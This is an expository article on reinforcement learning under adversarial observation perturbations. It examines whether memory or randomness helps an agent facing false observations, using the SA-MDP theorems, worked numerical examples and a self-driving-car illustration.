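# Does memory help or harm an agent whose observations are attacked?

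## Agents, false observations and memory

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, to choose a sequence of actions that collects as much reward as possible. The agent acts on observations, such as camera frames, sensor readings or the pixels of a video game, so anyone who can alter the observations can steer the agent without altering anything else. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* by attacking fully trained agents that play four Atari games. In many cases, changing each pixel's brightness by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced the agent's score by half or more. A change that small disappears when the frame is saved as an ordinary 8-bit image.

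Memory seems to help an agent whose observations are attacked, because the agent can compare a new observation with earlier ones and discount it if it does not fit. But everything the agent remembers came through the channel the attacker controls, so a false observation may keep doing damage after the attack has stopped. Which effect is larger depends on the kind of agent and the kind of attacker, so both need to be defined carefully.

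### A car that misreads its position

Suppose a car drives itself along a road. At each step it has a true state s, which consists of its position, speed and heading. It receives an observation o, such as a GPS position, and takes an action a, such as a turn of the wheel. The environment then moves to a new true state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a), and the agent earns a reward R(s, a, s′), for example 1 point for each step in the lane and −100 for hitting a wall. Both p and R depend on the car's true state, not on what it observes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduce the problem with a similar example, in which a car plans its route from slightly inaccurate GPS coordinates and crashes into a wall.

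This can happen to real cars through GPS spoofing, in which an attacker broadcasts counterfeit satellite signals at higher power than the authentic ones and the receiver locks on to them. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, put the price of a simple spoofer at 223 dollars. They also calculated that a sideways error of a little over 90 cm takes a self-driving car off the road, and an error of about 2.4 m puts it in the oncoming lane.

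A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards of an episode (one run of the task), usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times its face value. With γ = 0.9, a crash ten steps from now weighs about a third as much as a crash now. The value of a state is the average of this discounted sum when the agent starts there and follows the policy:

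V(s) = E[ r(1) + γ r(2) + γ² r(3) + … | start in s ]

### What the adversary may change

An observation adversary replaces the observation of the true state s with another one, ν(s), without changing s itself. The agent chooses its action based on ν(s), but the next state depends on that action and on s. Without limits, the adversary could make every state look the same, and the agent would learn nothing from its observations. The theory therefore gives each true state a perturbation set B(s) of observations that the adversary may show in that state. Zhang and colleagues named this model a state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. It consists of an ordinary Markov decision process (states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a discount factor) plus the sets B(s).

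The standard choice for B(s) is the set of all ŝ within distance ε of the true state s, so that ‖ŝ − s‖ ≤ ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice of distance, each number in the observation can change by at most ε. Other norms allow different attacks. When Huang and colleagues limited the sum of all pixel changes instead of the largest one, the best attack on a Pong agent was to draw a fake ball below the real one.

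For the car, let the observation be its sideways distance from the centre of the lane, with right as positive, and let ε be 0.5 m. A reading of −0.2 m is then compatible with any true position between −0.7 m and +0.3 m. The two ends of that range require opposite corrections, and a single reading is not enough to determine which is right. An ε of 5 cm would nearly remove this difficulty, but an ε of 5 m would make the reading useless. A claim that a policy is robust therefore means little without the value of ε. The choice of ε also affects training. Overly aggressive attacks can make the task effectively unsolvable, and overly weak ones produce little robustness, according to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

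Ordinary sensor noise also leaves the true state unchanged, but it follows fixed probabilities. A decision problem with such noise is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which each true state s produces each observation o with a known probability O(o|s). An agent that knows these probabilities can maintain a belief, which is a probability distribution over the true state given its observations and actions so far. A noisy receiver errs to the left as often on a cliff road as in a car park, whereas an adversary picks the error within B(s) that does the most harm at that spot. An attack is equivalent to sensor noise only if the adversary's rule is fixed, because a fixed rule amounts to a set of observation probabilities.

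Other attackers change the world itself. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent sees the true state, but the transition probabilities may be the worst in some set. For the car, this could mean ice on the road or a heavier load. In a two-player game, the opponent acts inside the environment, as another driver does. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, classify attacks by whether they alter observations or dynamics. The phrase "robust reinforcement learning" covers both. However, a theorem about altered dynamics does not automatically apply to false observations, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, warn readers not to confuse the two.

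### Policies with and without memory

A memoryless policy, also called stationary or Markovian, chooses the action from the current observation alone. In an ordinary decision process without an adversary, the best memoryless policy does as well as any policy with memory, because the current state already contains all the information relevant to the future. This reasoning does not apply under attack, because the agent no longer sees the current state.

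A history-dependent policy can use all past observations and actions, as well as the time. Suppose the car's reading one step ago was +0.4 m, which put its true position between −0.1 m and +0.9 m, and it has since driven straight along the lane. The new reading of −0.2 m allows positions between −0.7 m and +0.3 m. Only positions between −0.1 m and +0.3 m fit both readings, so remembering the earlier one narrows the range from 1 m to 40 cm. If the attacker shows the same offset at every step, the earlier readings don't narrow the range.

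Localization software for self-driving cars already checks new observations against memory. Shen and colleagues describe the most common design, a Kalman filter, which carries an estimate of position and its uncertainty from step to step and can discard a GPS reading that is too far from the estimate. Work on detecting spoofing uses a similar comparison. One attack in *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) freezes the reported position while the car keeps moving. Any single frozen reading could be true, but the series of readings contradicts the car's motion. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) deals with attacks that shift the reported position slowly. Each reading may stay plausible while the gap grows between the distance traveled according to the satellites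 and the distance measured by the car's own sensors.

Policies can also be deterministic or randomized. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same input. A randomized policy may draw a new action at every step, or draw a whole plan at the start of the episode and follow it. Following a plan takes memory, at least enough to recall which plan was drawn. Randomizing can help under attack, as it does in rock-paper-scissors, because an adversary who cannot predict the action has a harder time choosing a false observation that makes it a bad one.

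A full history grows without end, so in practice agents store a summary. A recurrent policy does this with two equations:

h(t) = f( h(t−1), o(t) )

a(t) drawn from π( h(t) )

The hidden state h(t) is a list of numbers of fixed length. At every step a trained neural network, f, combines the previous hidden state with the new observation to produce the new hidden state, which determines the action. Some designs also feed in the last action. Nothing in the equations makes h(t) a belief in the POMDP sense. Training shapes f to earn reward, so h(t) may or may not keep the information needed to detect a false observation, depending on whether keeping it increased reward during training.

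Most of the experiments with recurrent policies use long short-term memory (LSTM) as f. An LSTM carries an internal store, called the cell state, and its previous output from step to step, and together these form h in the equations. Three gates, each a list of numbers between 0 and 1, regulate the cell state. The forget gate sets how much of each stored number survives, the input gate how much new information enters, and the output gate how much of the cell state affects the current output. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a well-trained LSTM can preserve information over several hundred time steps. The network computes all three gates from the current input and its previous output (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). A false observation therefore influences both what enters the cell state and how much of the older, possibly correct, content remains.

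The boundary between agents with and without memory is a little blurred. The Atari agents of Huang and colleagues had no hidden state, but their input was the last four frames, which served as a short memory. A false frame drops out of this input after four steps, whereas a hidden state has no such cut-off.

Schott and colleagues write that an altered observation at step t affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the agent's decision at t. This is correct for memoryless policies, to which they restrict their notation. In a recurrent policy, a false observation can also alter the hidden state at t without changing the action at t, and the altered state can then change the action several steps later.

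### What the attacker can do and what it knows

Attacks with the same B(s) can still differ greatly, and several disputes about memory depend on differences that papers mention only briefly.

Huang and colleagues altered every observation, but in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) attacked only when the agent's preference for its best action over its worst, c(s) = max π(s, a) − min π(s, a), reached a threshold. In Pong, this happens when the ball is near the paddle; a false frame while the ball is far away changes nothing. Across five Atari games, this attack reduced the agents' reward as much as a constant attack did, with a quarter as many false observations. Unlike a memoryless policy, a policy with memory can check new observations against the true ones it received between attacks.

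An attack can also be limited over the whole episode instead of at each step. The usual ε limits each step separately, so the adversary can use its full strength at every step. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) instead caps the combined size of all the perturbations, √(Σ‖ε(t)‖²) ≤ B, where ε(t) is the perturbation at step t and B is now a single number. The adversary can then use the whole allowance at one decisive moment or spread it thinly over many steps.

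Analyses also differ in whether the adversary can adapt. In their 2020 formal analysis, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the adversary follows a fixed rule, under which the false observation depends only on the current true state. Kumar and colleagues allow the perturbation to depend on all earlier states, observations and actions. Against a memoryless policy, the adversary loses little by following a fixed rule, since the agent reacts to the same observation in the same way (or with the same probabilities) each time. Against a recurrent policy, it may lose a lot, because the best false observation at step t depends on what the policy's hidden state already contains, and the car can reach the same stretch of road twice with quite different memories.

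An adaptive adversary would therefore like to know the hidden state. If it has the network's weights and has recorded every observation the agent received, it can compute h(t), because f is deterministic. Without the weights, it has to guess h(t) from the agent's behaviour, which is why Zhang and colleagues gave the adversary its own LSTM when they attacked LSTM policies in 2021. If the agent drew a random plan at the start of the episode and keeps it in the hidden state, an adversary that can read the hidden state can also read the plan, and the randomness no longer protects the rest of the episode.

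### Three questions

"Does memory help?" runs together at least three questions, and people who seem to disagree about it are sometimes answering different ones.

1. Does the best possible policy use memory? This belongs to mathematics. One fixes the decision process, B(s) and the kind of adversary, and asks whether some history-dependent policy guarantees more reward than every memoryless one.

2. Do trained recurrent policies lose less reward under attack than trained memoryless ones? This is a matter of experiment. The usual measure is the worst-case reward, the lowest average episode reward that any of the attacks tried could force.

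3. Can anything be proved about a particular policy with memory? Such a proof is a certificate: it shows that a stated property holds for every perturbation within a stated limit, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

Even if the answer to question 1 is yes, and a good policy with memory exists, training may not find it. Zhang and colleagues' 2021 analysis suggested that history should help, but they acknowledged that solving for the optimal policy is feasible only in relatively simple environments, so they trained LSTMs and measured their performance. They trained some in the ordinary way and others by alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), in which the agent and adversary take turns improving against each other. If such an LSTM does badly, the cause may be the training rather than memory.

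A good experimental score does not prove that an agent is robust, because a stronger attack could lower its reward further. The measured worst-case reward is therefore an upper estimate of the true worst case. This problem is worse for recurrent policies, because their hidden state makes them harder to attack. An LSTM may keep more of its reward because it resists false observations, or because attacks that are sufficient against a memoryless policy are too weak to expose its failures.

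Certificates avoid that worry but address a narrower question. Some guarantee that the agent's action at a given step stays the same under any permitted perturbation. Kumar and colleagues point out that if this guarantee fails at even one step, the bound it implies on total reward becomes vacuous or impractical to compute. They instead certify a lower bound on the reward of the whole episode. Either kind of reward bound can be correct but too low to be useful. A policy can also be robust without a certificate, and having one doesn't mean that a policy is close to the best available.

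## What the state-adversarial model proves about randomness and memory

Most later work on whether the best possible policy uses memory starts from five theorems that Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020. These theorems are narrower than the claim they are often cited to support, that an attacked agent needs randomness or memory.

In the paper's notation, an SA-MDP is a 6-tuple (S, A, B, R, p, γ), where S is the set of true states and A is the set of actions. The adversary follows a fixed, deterministic function ν that depends only on the current true state, and ν(s) must belong to B(s), the set of observations the adversary may show the agent in state s. Most attacks published by then fit this description because they computed the false observation from the current input and a network with fixed weights. The agent's policy π is memoryless, so in state s it takes action a with probability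 π(a|ν(s)). The agent commits to π first, and the adversary then picks the worst ν for that π.

### The worst adversary for a fixed policy

Suppose both π and ν are fixed. Together they assign action probabilities to every true state, so the pair is simply another memoryless policy in the ordinary decision process. Theorem 1 is the usual recursive equation, called a Bellman equation, for this combined policy:

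Ṽ(s) = Σ_a π(a|ν(s)) Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′) ]

The tilde marks a value under attack. The value of a state is the average reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to.

Theorem 2 keeps π fixed and lets the adversary choose. The equation then has a minimum in front:

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a|ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′) ]

The proof treats the adversary as an agent with its own decision process. Its actions are the observations it can show, and its reward is the negative of the original agent's reward. If it shows ŝ in state s, the next state is s′ with probability Σ_a π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a). A large fixed penalty keeps it from showing anything outside B(s).

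Since the adversary's problem is an ordinary decision process, standard theory shows that a single deterministic adversary is the worst for every starting state. Memory would not make it stronger, for the same reason that an unattacked agent needs none. Considering only deterministic, memoryless adversaries therefore does not understate the worst attack, as long as the agent's policy is also memoryless. Against a recurrent policy, the same construction works if the adversary's state includes the agent's hidden state h(t) as well as s, but the problem becomes far larger.

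Theorem 2 also gives a way to compute the worst case. One can start from any guess for Ṽ and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the equation. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, about 460 passes are enough to reduce the error a hundredfold.

### Why this does not find the best policy

In an ordinary decision process, an agent can pick the best action for each state separately. An attacked agent chooses an action for each observation, and the adversary may show it the same observation in several states. An action that helps in one of those states can do harm in another.

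Zhang and colleagues call a policy optimal if, in every state, its value under its own worst adversary is at least as high as the value of any other policy under that policy's worst adversary. With this definition they prove two negative results:

- Theorem 3: there is an SA-MDP with a randomized memoryless policy that no deterministic memoryless policy matches or exceeds in every state.
- Theorem 4: there is an SA-MDP in which no memoryless policy, randomized or deterministic, is optimal.

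Both results would be false in an ordinary decision process. But each shows only that an example exists, and compares memoryless policies only with one another, so neither implies that memory always helps, or even that it helps in the example used for the proof.

### The three-state example

That example has states S1, S2 and S3, actions A1 and A2, and γ = 0.99. The adversary may show any state as any other, so B(s) contains all three states for every s.

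The transition list in the paper's appendix conflicts with the rest of the example. In the list, A1 moves the agent from S2 to S3 and from S3 to S2, yet the rewards include one for taking A1 in S2 and remaining there. The paper's values fit only if A1 keeps the agent in its current state and A2 moves it from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3 and from S3 back to S1, with a reward of 1 for leaving S1, 1 for staying in S2 or S3, and 0 otherwise. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) also read the example this way when they reuse it in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*.

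Without an attack, the agent plays A2 in S1 and A1 in the other two states, and gets a reward of 1 at every step. Its discounted return from any starting state is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An adversary can reduce this to 0 by showing S2 when the agent is in S1, and S1 when it is in S2 or S3, because the agent then takes the wrong action every time.

An agent that plays A1 and A2 with equal probability does better under attack. It has a one-in-two chance of a reward in every state, and its value is 50 from every starting state. False observations don't change that value because the agent doesn't use its observations.

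There are eight deterministic memoryless policies. Six play A1 for some observations and A2 for others, so the adversary can induce the wrong action in any state, and their value is 0 everywhere. The other two play the same action whatever the observation. Always playing A1 has value 0 from S1 and 100 from S2 or S3. Always playing A2 takes the agent round the circle with one reward per lap, giving values of 33.67, 33.00 and 33.33 from S1, S2 and S3.

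This proves Theorem 3, since each deterministic policy earns less than the coin's 50 in at least one state. However, always playing A1 earns twice as much as the coin from S2 and S3.

Theorem 4 follows from the same numbers. An optimal policy would have to match "always A1" by earning 100 from S2 and S3, and match the coin-flip policy by earning at least 50 from S1. To earn 100 from S2 and S3, it must play A1 whatever state the adversary shows. But then it also plays A1 in S1 and earns nothing from there.

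### What memory adds in this example

The calculations in this part also use the paper's example to measure how much memory is worth. They are new, not results from the literature. Each policy's score is its value from the worst of the three starting states.

The best memoryless policy can ignore its observations. If a policy reacts differently to different observations, the adversary can show it the same one at every step, and it then behaves exactly like a policy with fixed action probabilities. Reacting to observations therefore cannot raise the guarantee, which leaves only the probability p of playing A1 to choose. The agent keeps leaving the states where staying is rewarded if p is low, while it stays stuck in S1 for a long time if p is too close to 1. The best compromise is p ≈ 0.9, which gives values of about 60.7 from S1, 65.9 from S2 and 63.4 from S3.

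This agent's weakness is that it cannot tell whether it has already moved. It leaves S1 after ten steps on average, which is useful, and then leaves S2 after another ten, which is not. An agent that remembers its own actions can avoid this. At the start of the episode, let it draw one of three plans with equal probability:

- play A1 forever;
- play A2 once, then A1 forever;
- play A2 twice, then A1 forever.

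From each starting state, two of the three plans end in a state where staying is rewarded, and each is worth 99 to 100. The third ends in S1 and is worth 0. The three plans average about 66.3 from every starting state.

No policy can do much better, even with memory. Suppose the adversary always shows S1, and three copies of the agent start in different states but use the same random draws. They see the same observations, so they take the same actions. A1 keeps each copy in its current state and A2 moves each to the next, so the three copies always occupy different states. The copies in S2 and S3 earn 1 each when all three play A1, and only the copy in S1 earns anything when they play A2. Together they earn at most 2 per step, or 200 over the discounted episode, so at least one copy earns no more than 66.7.

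This limit applies to an LSTM of any size that doesn't receive rewards as input. If the agent sees its true rewards, the problem nearly disappears. The agent plays A1 once. If the reward is 1, it is in S2 or S3 and should stay. If the reward is 0, it is in S1 and should play A2 once before staying. This strategy earns 99 from S1 and 100 from the other states. The theory usually excludes such feedback. For example, Zhang and colleagues (2021) defined history-dependent policies using a history of observations and actions, without rewards.

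| Policy | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum, attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Always A1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Always A2 | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | Zhang and colleagues |
| A1 with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 | new arithmetic |
| Fixed schedule, no randomness | 66.6 | 66.2 | 66.2 | new arithmetic |
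| One of three plans, drawn at the start | 66.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 | new arithmetic |
| Agent that sees its true rewards | 99 | 100 | 100 | new arithmetic |

Memory helps here because it lets the agent count its own moves. False observations cannot corrupt that count as long as the agent keeps it separate from what it sees. Remembering the observations would not help, because the adversary can make them worthless, even when the agent compares them with one another. The agent also doesn't have to store a plan. It can play A2 on the first step with probability 2/3 and, if it does, play A2 again on the second step with probability 1/2. It plays A1 on every other step. This gives the same three plans with the same probabilities.

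Here, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, randomness protects the agent against not knowing where it started. An adversary that knew which plan the agent had drawn could not exploit this knowledge, because the plans do not depend on observations. But if someone could choose the starting state after reading the plan, the guarantee would drop to 0.

An agent that counts steps can do almost as well without randomness. Suppose it plays A1 for 40 steps, A2 once, A1 for 69 steps, A2 once more, and then A1 forever. From each of the three possible starts, it then spends about a third of the episode, measured by discounted weight, stuck in S1. This schedule is worth at least 66.2 from every state, which is more than any memoryless policy can guarantee and only 0.1 less than the random draw. So Theorem 3 shows that randomness can be valuable to a memoryless agent, but not that an agent with a step counter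 needs it. The schedule depends on a discount factor close to 1, which means that spreading the bad stretch over time loses little value.

### How much an attack can cost

The coin loses nothing under attack because it acts in the same way whatever it observes. Theorem 5 extends this to policies that react to their observations a little. For any memoryless policy π, with V its ordinary value and Ṽ its value under the worst adversary,

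max over s of [ V(s) − Ṽ(s) ] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D_TV( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) )

α = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1−γ)² ] · max |R|

D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two action distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the agent has the same action probabilities for s and ŝ, and 1 if the two observations never lead to the same action.

The printed constant appears to be slightly too small, because one term of the derivation lacks a factor of 1/(1−γ). A two-state example with γ = 0.5 violates the printed bound. In the good state, the first action earns 1 and stays there, while the second earns −1 and leads to a bad state that pays −1 forever. The policy always takes the first action when it observes the good state, but takes the second 10% of the time when it observes the bad state. If the adversary can show the bad state in place of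 the good one, the value of the good state falls from 2 to about 1.27, a loss of 0.73, which exceeds the printed bound of 0.6. Restoring the missing factor gives α = 2 max|R|/(1−γ)², which raises the bound to 0.8. The correction is small at γ = 0.99, where the constant rises from 19,802 to 20,000 when max|R| = 1.

The size of both constants matters more in practice. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only if a false observation changes the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. For the ordinary optimum in the three-state example, D_TV is 1, and the formula gives a bound of nearly 20,000, while the actual loss is 100.

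Zhang and colleagues used the theorem mainly to justify a training method that penalizes a policy for changing its action probabilities when the observation changes within B(s). The theorem only partly supports this method, because it limits how much reward a policy loses to an attack, not how much it earns overall. The coin loses nothing to an attack but earns only half of what is possible without one. The theorem also covers only memoryless policies, because it doesn't account for changes to a hidden state.

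### Is "best in every state" the right standard?

In an ordinary decision process, requiring a policy to be best from every starting state adds no difficulty, because the agent sees its state and can act accordingly. Under attack, the requirement is much stricter, because the agent doesn't know its starting state, yet its policy is compared with policies that may suit only that state. A policy can fail the requirement simply because the agent would do better if it knew where it started.

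Zhang and colleagues concluded from Theorems 3 and 4 that the classic definition of optimality is probably unsuitable for SA-MDPs. They suggested either changing the definition or allowing a richer class of policies, such as history-dependent ones.

Kaplowitz and colleagues proved that in the three-state example, not even a history-dependent policy is best from every state. To earn any reward from S1 when the adversary reports the truth, a policy must play A2 with nonzero probability after some number of reports of S1, during which it has played only A1. If the agent starts in S3 instead, the adversary can report S1 just as often and produce the same history. The agent then sometimes plays A2 in S3 and misses a reward there, so its value from S3 is below the 100 that "always A1" earns.

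The argument with three copies shows that even with memory, no policy can be best from every state. The best value from S1, considered alone, is 100, which comes from playing A2 once and then A1. The best values from S2 and S3 are also 100. A policy that was best from all three states would need values totaling 300, but no policy can guarantee a total above 200.

Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, changed the definition instead. They study several agents that share a reward, each with its own observation adversary, and they find the same difficulty: a policy that is best in every state need not exist. They then weight each state's value under attack by the probability that the episode starts there, and look for the policy with the highest weighted average:

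maximize over π: Σ_s Pr(start in s) · Ṽ(s)

With finitely many states and actions, some policy always attains the maximum weighted average, because the average changes continuously with the action probabilities and the set of possible probabilities is closed and bounded. The same adversary is worst in every state, so it makes no difference whether the adversary minimizes each state's value or their average.

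Judged in this way, the three-state example no longer gives a single answer about memory. These figures are again new arithmetic:

| Where the episode starts | Best without memory | Best with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly in S1 | 60.7 | 100 |
| Certainly in S2, or certainly in S3 | 100 | 100 |
| In each state with probability 1/3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Unknown, judged by the worst case | 60.7 | 66.3 |

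If the agent always starts in S1, remembering a single move raises its value by almost 40. If all three starting states are equally likely, always choosing A1 reaches the limit of 66.7, and neither memory nor randomness can improve on it. The transitions, rewards and perturbation sets are the same in both cases.

A game that Han and colleagues use shows that memory can fail to improve even the guarantee for the worst starting state. In the first of its two states, both agents earn 1 if they choose the same action, and in the second they earn 1 if they choose different ones. Choosing the same action also switches the state. The adversaries may show the agents either state at any time, and γ is again 0.99. Agents who choose at random get 50 from either starting state, and memory cannot improve that guarantee. If both agents always see the first state, exactly one of the two possible starts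 earns a reward at each step, so the two values add up to 100 and the lower one is at most 50.

Using a starting distribution also has a drawback, because someone has to specify it. If all starting states are equally likely, "always A1" is optimal even though it earns nothing in a third of episodes. A designer who cannot accept that may prefer to judge policies by their worst starting state.

Kaplowitz and colleagues also give the adversary memory. They prove that, for a given starting distribution, there is a history-dependent policy with the best worst-case value, and that it forms an equilibrium with some adversary, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own policy. The proof starts with episodes of limited length, where each side picks a complete plan at random before the episode begins. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium between these random choices.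 A theorem by Harold Kuhn then shows that a player who remembers what it has seen and done can randomize at each step instead, just as the draw of three plans above became a 2/3 chance followed by a 1/2 chance. The result extends to endless episodes because discounting makes rewards in the distant future negligible.

Kaplowitz and colleagues also computed such equilibria for small problems. One was a 12-decision version of the Atari game Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. From the game's default start, the agent could play optimally without using its observations, so the adversary had no effect. To make observations matter, they started the game at random from one of two similar screens that the adversary could pass off as each other. The value was 0.857 without an adversary, about 0.759 with an adversary when both sides were memoryless, and 0.817 when both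 had memory. Giving both sides memory recovered about three fifths of the loss.

In a two-step game of their own design, the value instead fell from 0.25 when both sides were memoryless to 0 when both had memory. An agent can always ignore what it remembers, so this doesn't show that memory harms it. If the game meets the definition of an SA-MDP, no memoryless policy can guarantee 0.25. By the reasoning behind Theorem 2, such a guarantee would also hold against an adversary with memory, and an agent with memory could get 0.25 by using the same policy. The 0.25 must therefore depend on the adversary being restricted too.

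### Are such cases rare?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*. They accept the theorems but dispute their importance, arguing that the states that cause the trouble make up a negligible part of complex tasks. They consider only problems in which every observation the adversary can show has the same best action as the true state. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), an earlier version of the work, calls this the consistency assumption of policy.

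Under that condition, the ordinary optimal policy takes the right action on every observation the adversary may show, so it loses nothing to the attack. No policy can do better than the unattacked optimum, so the best policy in every state is deterministic and memoryless. Li and colleagues support the condition with theoretical analysis and with standard attacks on trained agents, in which the false observation changed the network's action but not which action was best.

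This is plausible for the tiny pixel changes of Huang and colleagues. The altered frame still shows where the ball is, but the agent fails because its network responds badly to the frame. Better training could in principle repair the failure without memory. Li and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which keeps the network's average error small but allows large errors at particular inputs. They train against the largest error instead.

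The condition fails when B(s) is wide enough to hide which action is right. It fails in every state of the three-state example, because the adversary can always show an observation that calls for the other action. In the car example, it fails in only some positions. With an ε of 5 cm, only positions within 5 cm of the lane's centre can appear to be on the wrong side of it. The car will spend much of its time there, but a slight turn the wrong way does little damage that close to the centre. With an ε of 0.5 m, the same reading can call for a large correction in either direction, and a memoryless policy cannot learn which, however much it trains.

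## When the best policy needs memory and when it does not

Earlier readings may help the car choose which way to steer, but how much depends on what the agent knows about the adversary. The easiest case is when the adversary follows a fixed rule that the agent knows.

### A known adversary acts like a noisy sensor

Let ν(ŝ|s) be the probability that the adversary shows ŝ when the true state is s. Zhang and colleagues (2021, Lemma 2) proved that if these probabilities never change, the agent faces a POMDP with ν in place of the sensor noise O(o|s). Russo and Proutiere (2019) had already described the attacked agent's problem as a POMDP in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, and inferred that deterministic memoryless policies are inadequate for it.

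False observations differ in this respect from attacks on the world itself. If an adversary pushes the car sideways by a fixed rule, the pushes become part of the transition probabilities. The agent still sees the true state, so it needs no memory.

In a POMDP, the belief contains everything in the history that matters for the future. After taking action a and receiving observation o, the agent replaces its belief b with

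b′(s′) = ν(o|s′) · Σ_s p(s′|s, a) b(s) / c

where c is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The sum carries the old belief forward through the action. The factor ν(o|s′) then raises the states in which the adversary would often show o and lowers the others.

Suppose a road has four lanes, numbered from the left, and the car starts in lane 2 or lane 3 with equal probability. The adversary reports the correct lane 80% of the time and the other of these two lanes 20% of the time. The first report is "lane 2", so the belief is 0.8 for lane 2 and 0.2 for lane 3. The car moves one lane to the left, which shifts the belief to 0.8 for lane 1 and 0.2 for lane 2. The adversary now reports lane 2 half the time when the car is in lane 1, and always when it is in lane 2. The second report is again "lane 2". The weights are now 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for lane 1 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for lane 2,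 which gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

So the car is probably in lane 1, although the latest report was lane 2. An agent that had forgotten the first report and gave both lanes equal weight would calculate a probability of 1/3 for lane 1 and conclude that the car is probably in lane 2.

The result depends on the assumed rule being correct. If the adversary's first report were wrong 80% of the time instead of right 80% of the time, the correct probability for lane 1 would be 1/9, and remembering the first report would mislead the agent. An agent that knows only B(s), in this case that a report can be off by one lane, cannot calculate these probabilities. It can only rule out impossible lanes, and here both lanes are possible.

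### The gridworld controller

Zhang and colleagues tested the POMDP view in a small gridworld. The agent earns 1 for reaching the target, which ends the game, and −1 whenever it enters a trap, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The adversary may report any of the four neighbouring cells in place of the true one. The policy is a table, so its failures cannot come from a neural network misreading its input. Zhang and colleagues call such failures an intrinsic weakness of the policy.

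Without an attack, the optimal policy leads the agent to the target. Against the worst adversary for that policy, the agent repeatedly runs into a trap. Zhang and colleagues give the agent's reward as −∞. That must be an undiscounted total, because with γ = 0.9 a penalty of 1 at every step adds up to no more than 10.

They then kept this adversary fixed and gave the resulting POMDP to SARSOP, a program that computes approximately optimal policies for such problems, which produced a finite-state controller with 8 memory states (three bits of memory). The controller's current memory state determines the action, and each new observation moves it to the next memory state. With this controller, the agent almost cancelled the attack and earned close to the perfect reward.

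However, SARSOP fitted the controller to one known adversary, which was the worst one for a different policy, the memoryless optimum. Until someone computes the worst adversary for the controller itself, its near-perfect reward is only an upper limit on its worst-case reward. An exact computation is feasible on a grid of 100 cells, because there are only 800 pairs of cell and memory state.

Knowing the adversary's rule can also matter more than having memory. In the three-state example, the attack that reduces the ordinary optimum to 0 shows the agent S2 when it is in S1, and S1 when it is in any other state. An agent that knows this can play A2 when it sees S2 and A1 when it sees S1. It earns the full 100 without memory, although no policy can guarantee more than 66.7 from every start.

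### How far randomness goes without memory

Researchers studied memoryless policies for POMDPs long before anyone attacked neural networks. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) used a problem with two states that look identical to the agent. In the first state, action B gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the second state, while action A gives −R and leaves it in place. In the second state, A gives R and moves the agent to the first state, while B gives −R and leaves it in place.

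An agent that could see the state would earn R at every step. A deterministic memoryless agent always sees the same observation, so it always takes the same action. It earns R at most once and then loses R at every later step. An agent that chooses its action by coin toss at every step earns an average reward of 0. Since R can be any size, randomization can improve on the best deterministic memoryless policy by any amount and still fall short of the fully informed optimum by any amount.

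Singh and colleagues also show that alternating between A and B does better than flipping a coin if γ is above 0.5. At worst, the agent loses R on the first step and then earns R on every later step. To alternate, the agent must remember at least whether the current step is odd or even. Singh and colleagues excluded policies with memory from the rest of their paper, and they say that only "computational economics" justifies the restriction.

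A slightly better policy exists. Taking A always leaves the agent in the first state and taking B always leaves it in the second, so the agent can tell its current state from its last action. If it chooses its first action by a coin toss and then always takes the opposite of its last action, its average reward is zero on the first step and it earns R on every later one. The table gives the values for R = 1 and γ = 0.9, calculated from the definitions above.

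| Policy | Better start | Worse start |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that sees the state | 10 | 10 |
| Always the same action | −8 | −10 |
| Coin toss at every step | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating actions | 10 | 8 |
| Coin toss once, then the opposite of the last action | 9 | 9 |

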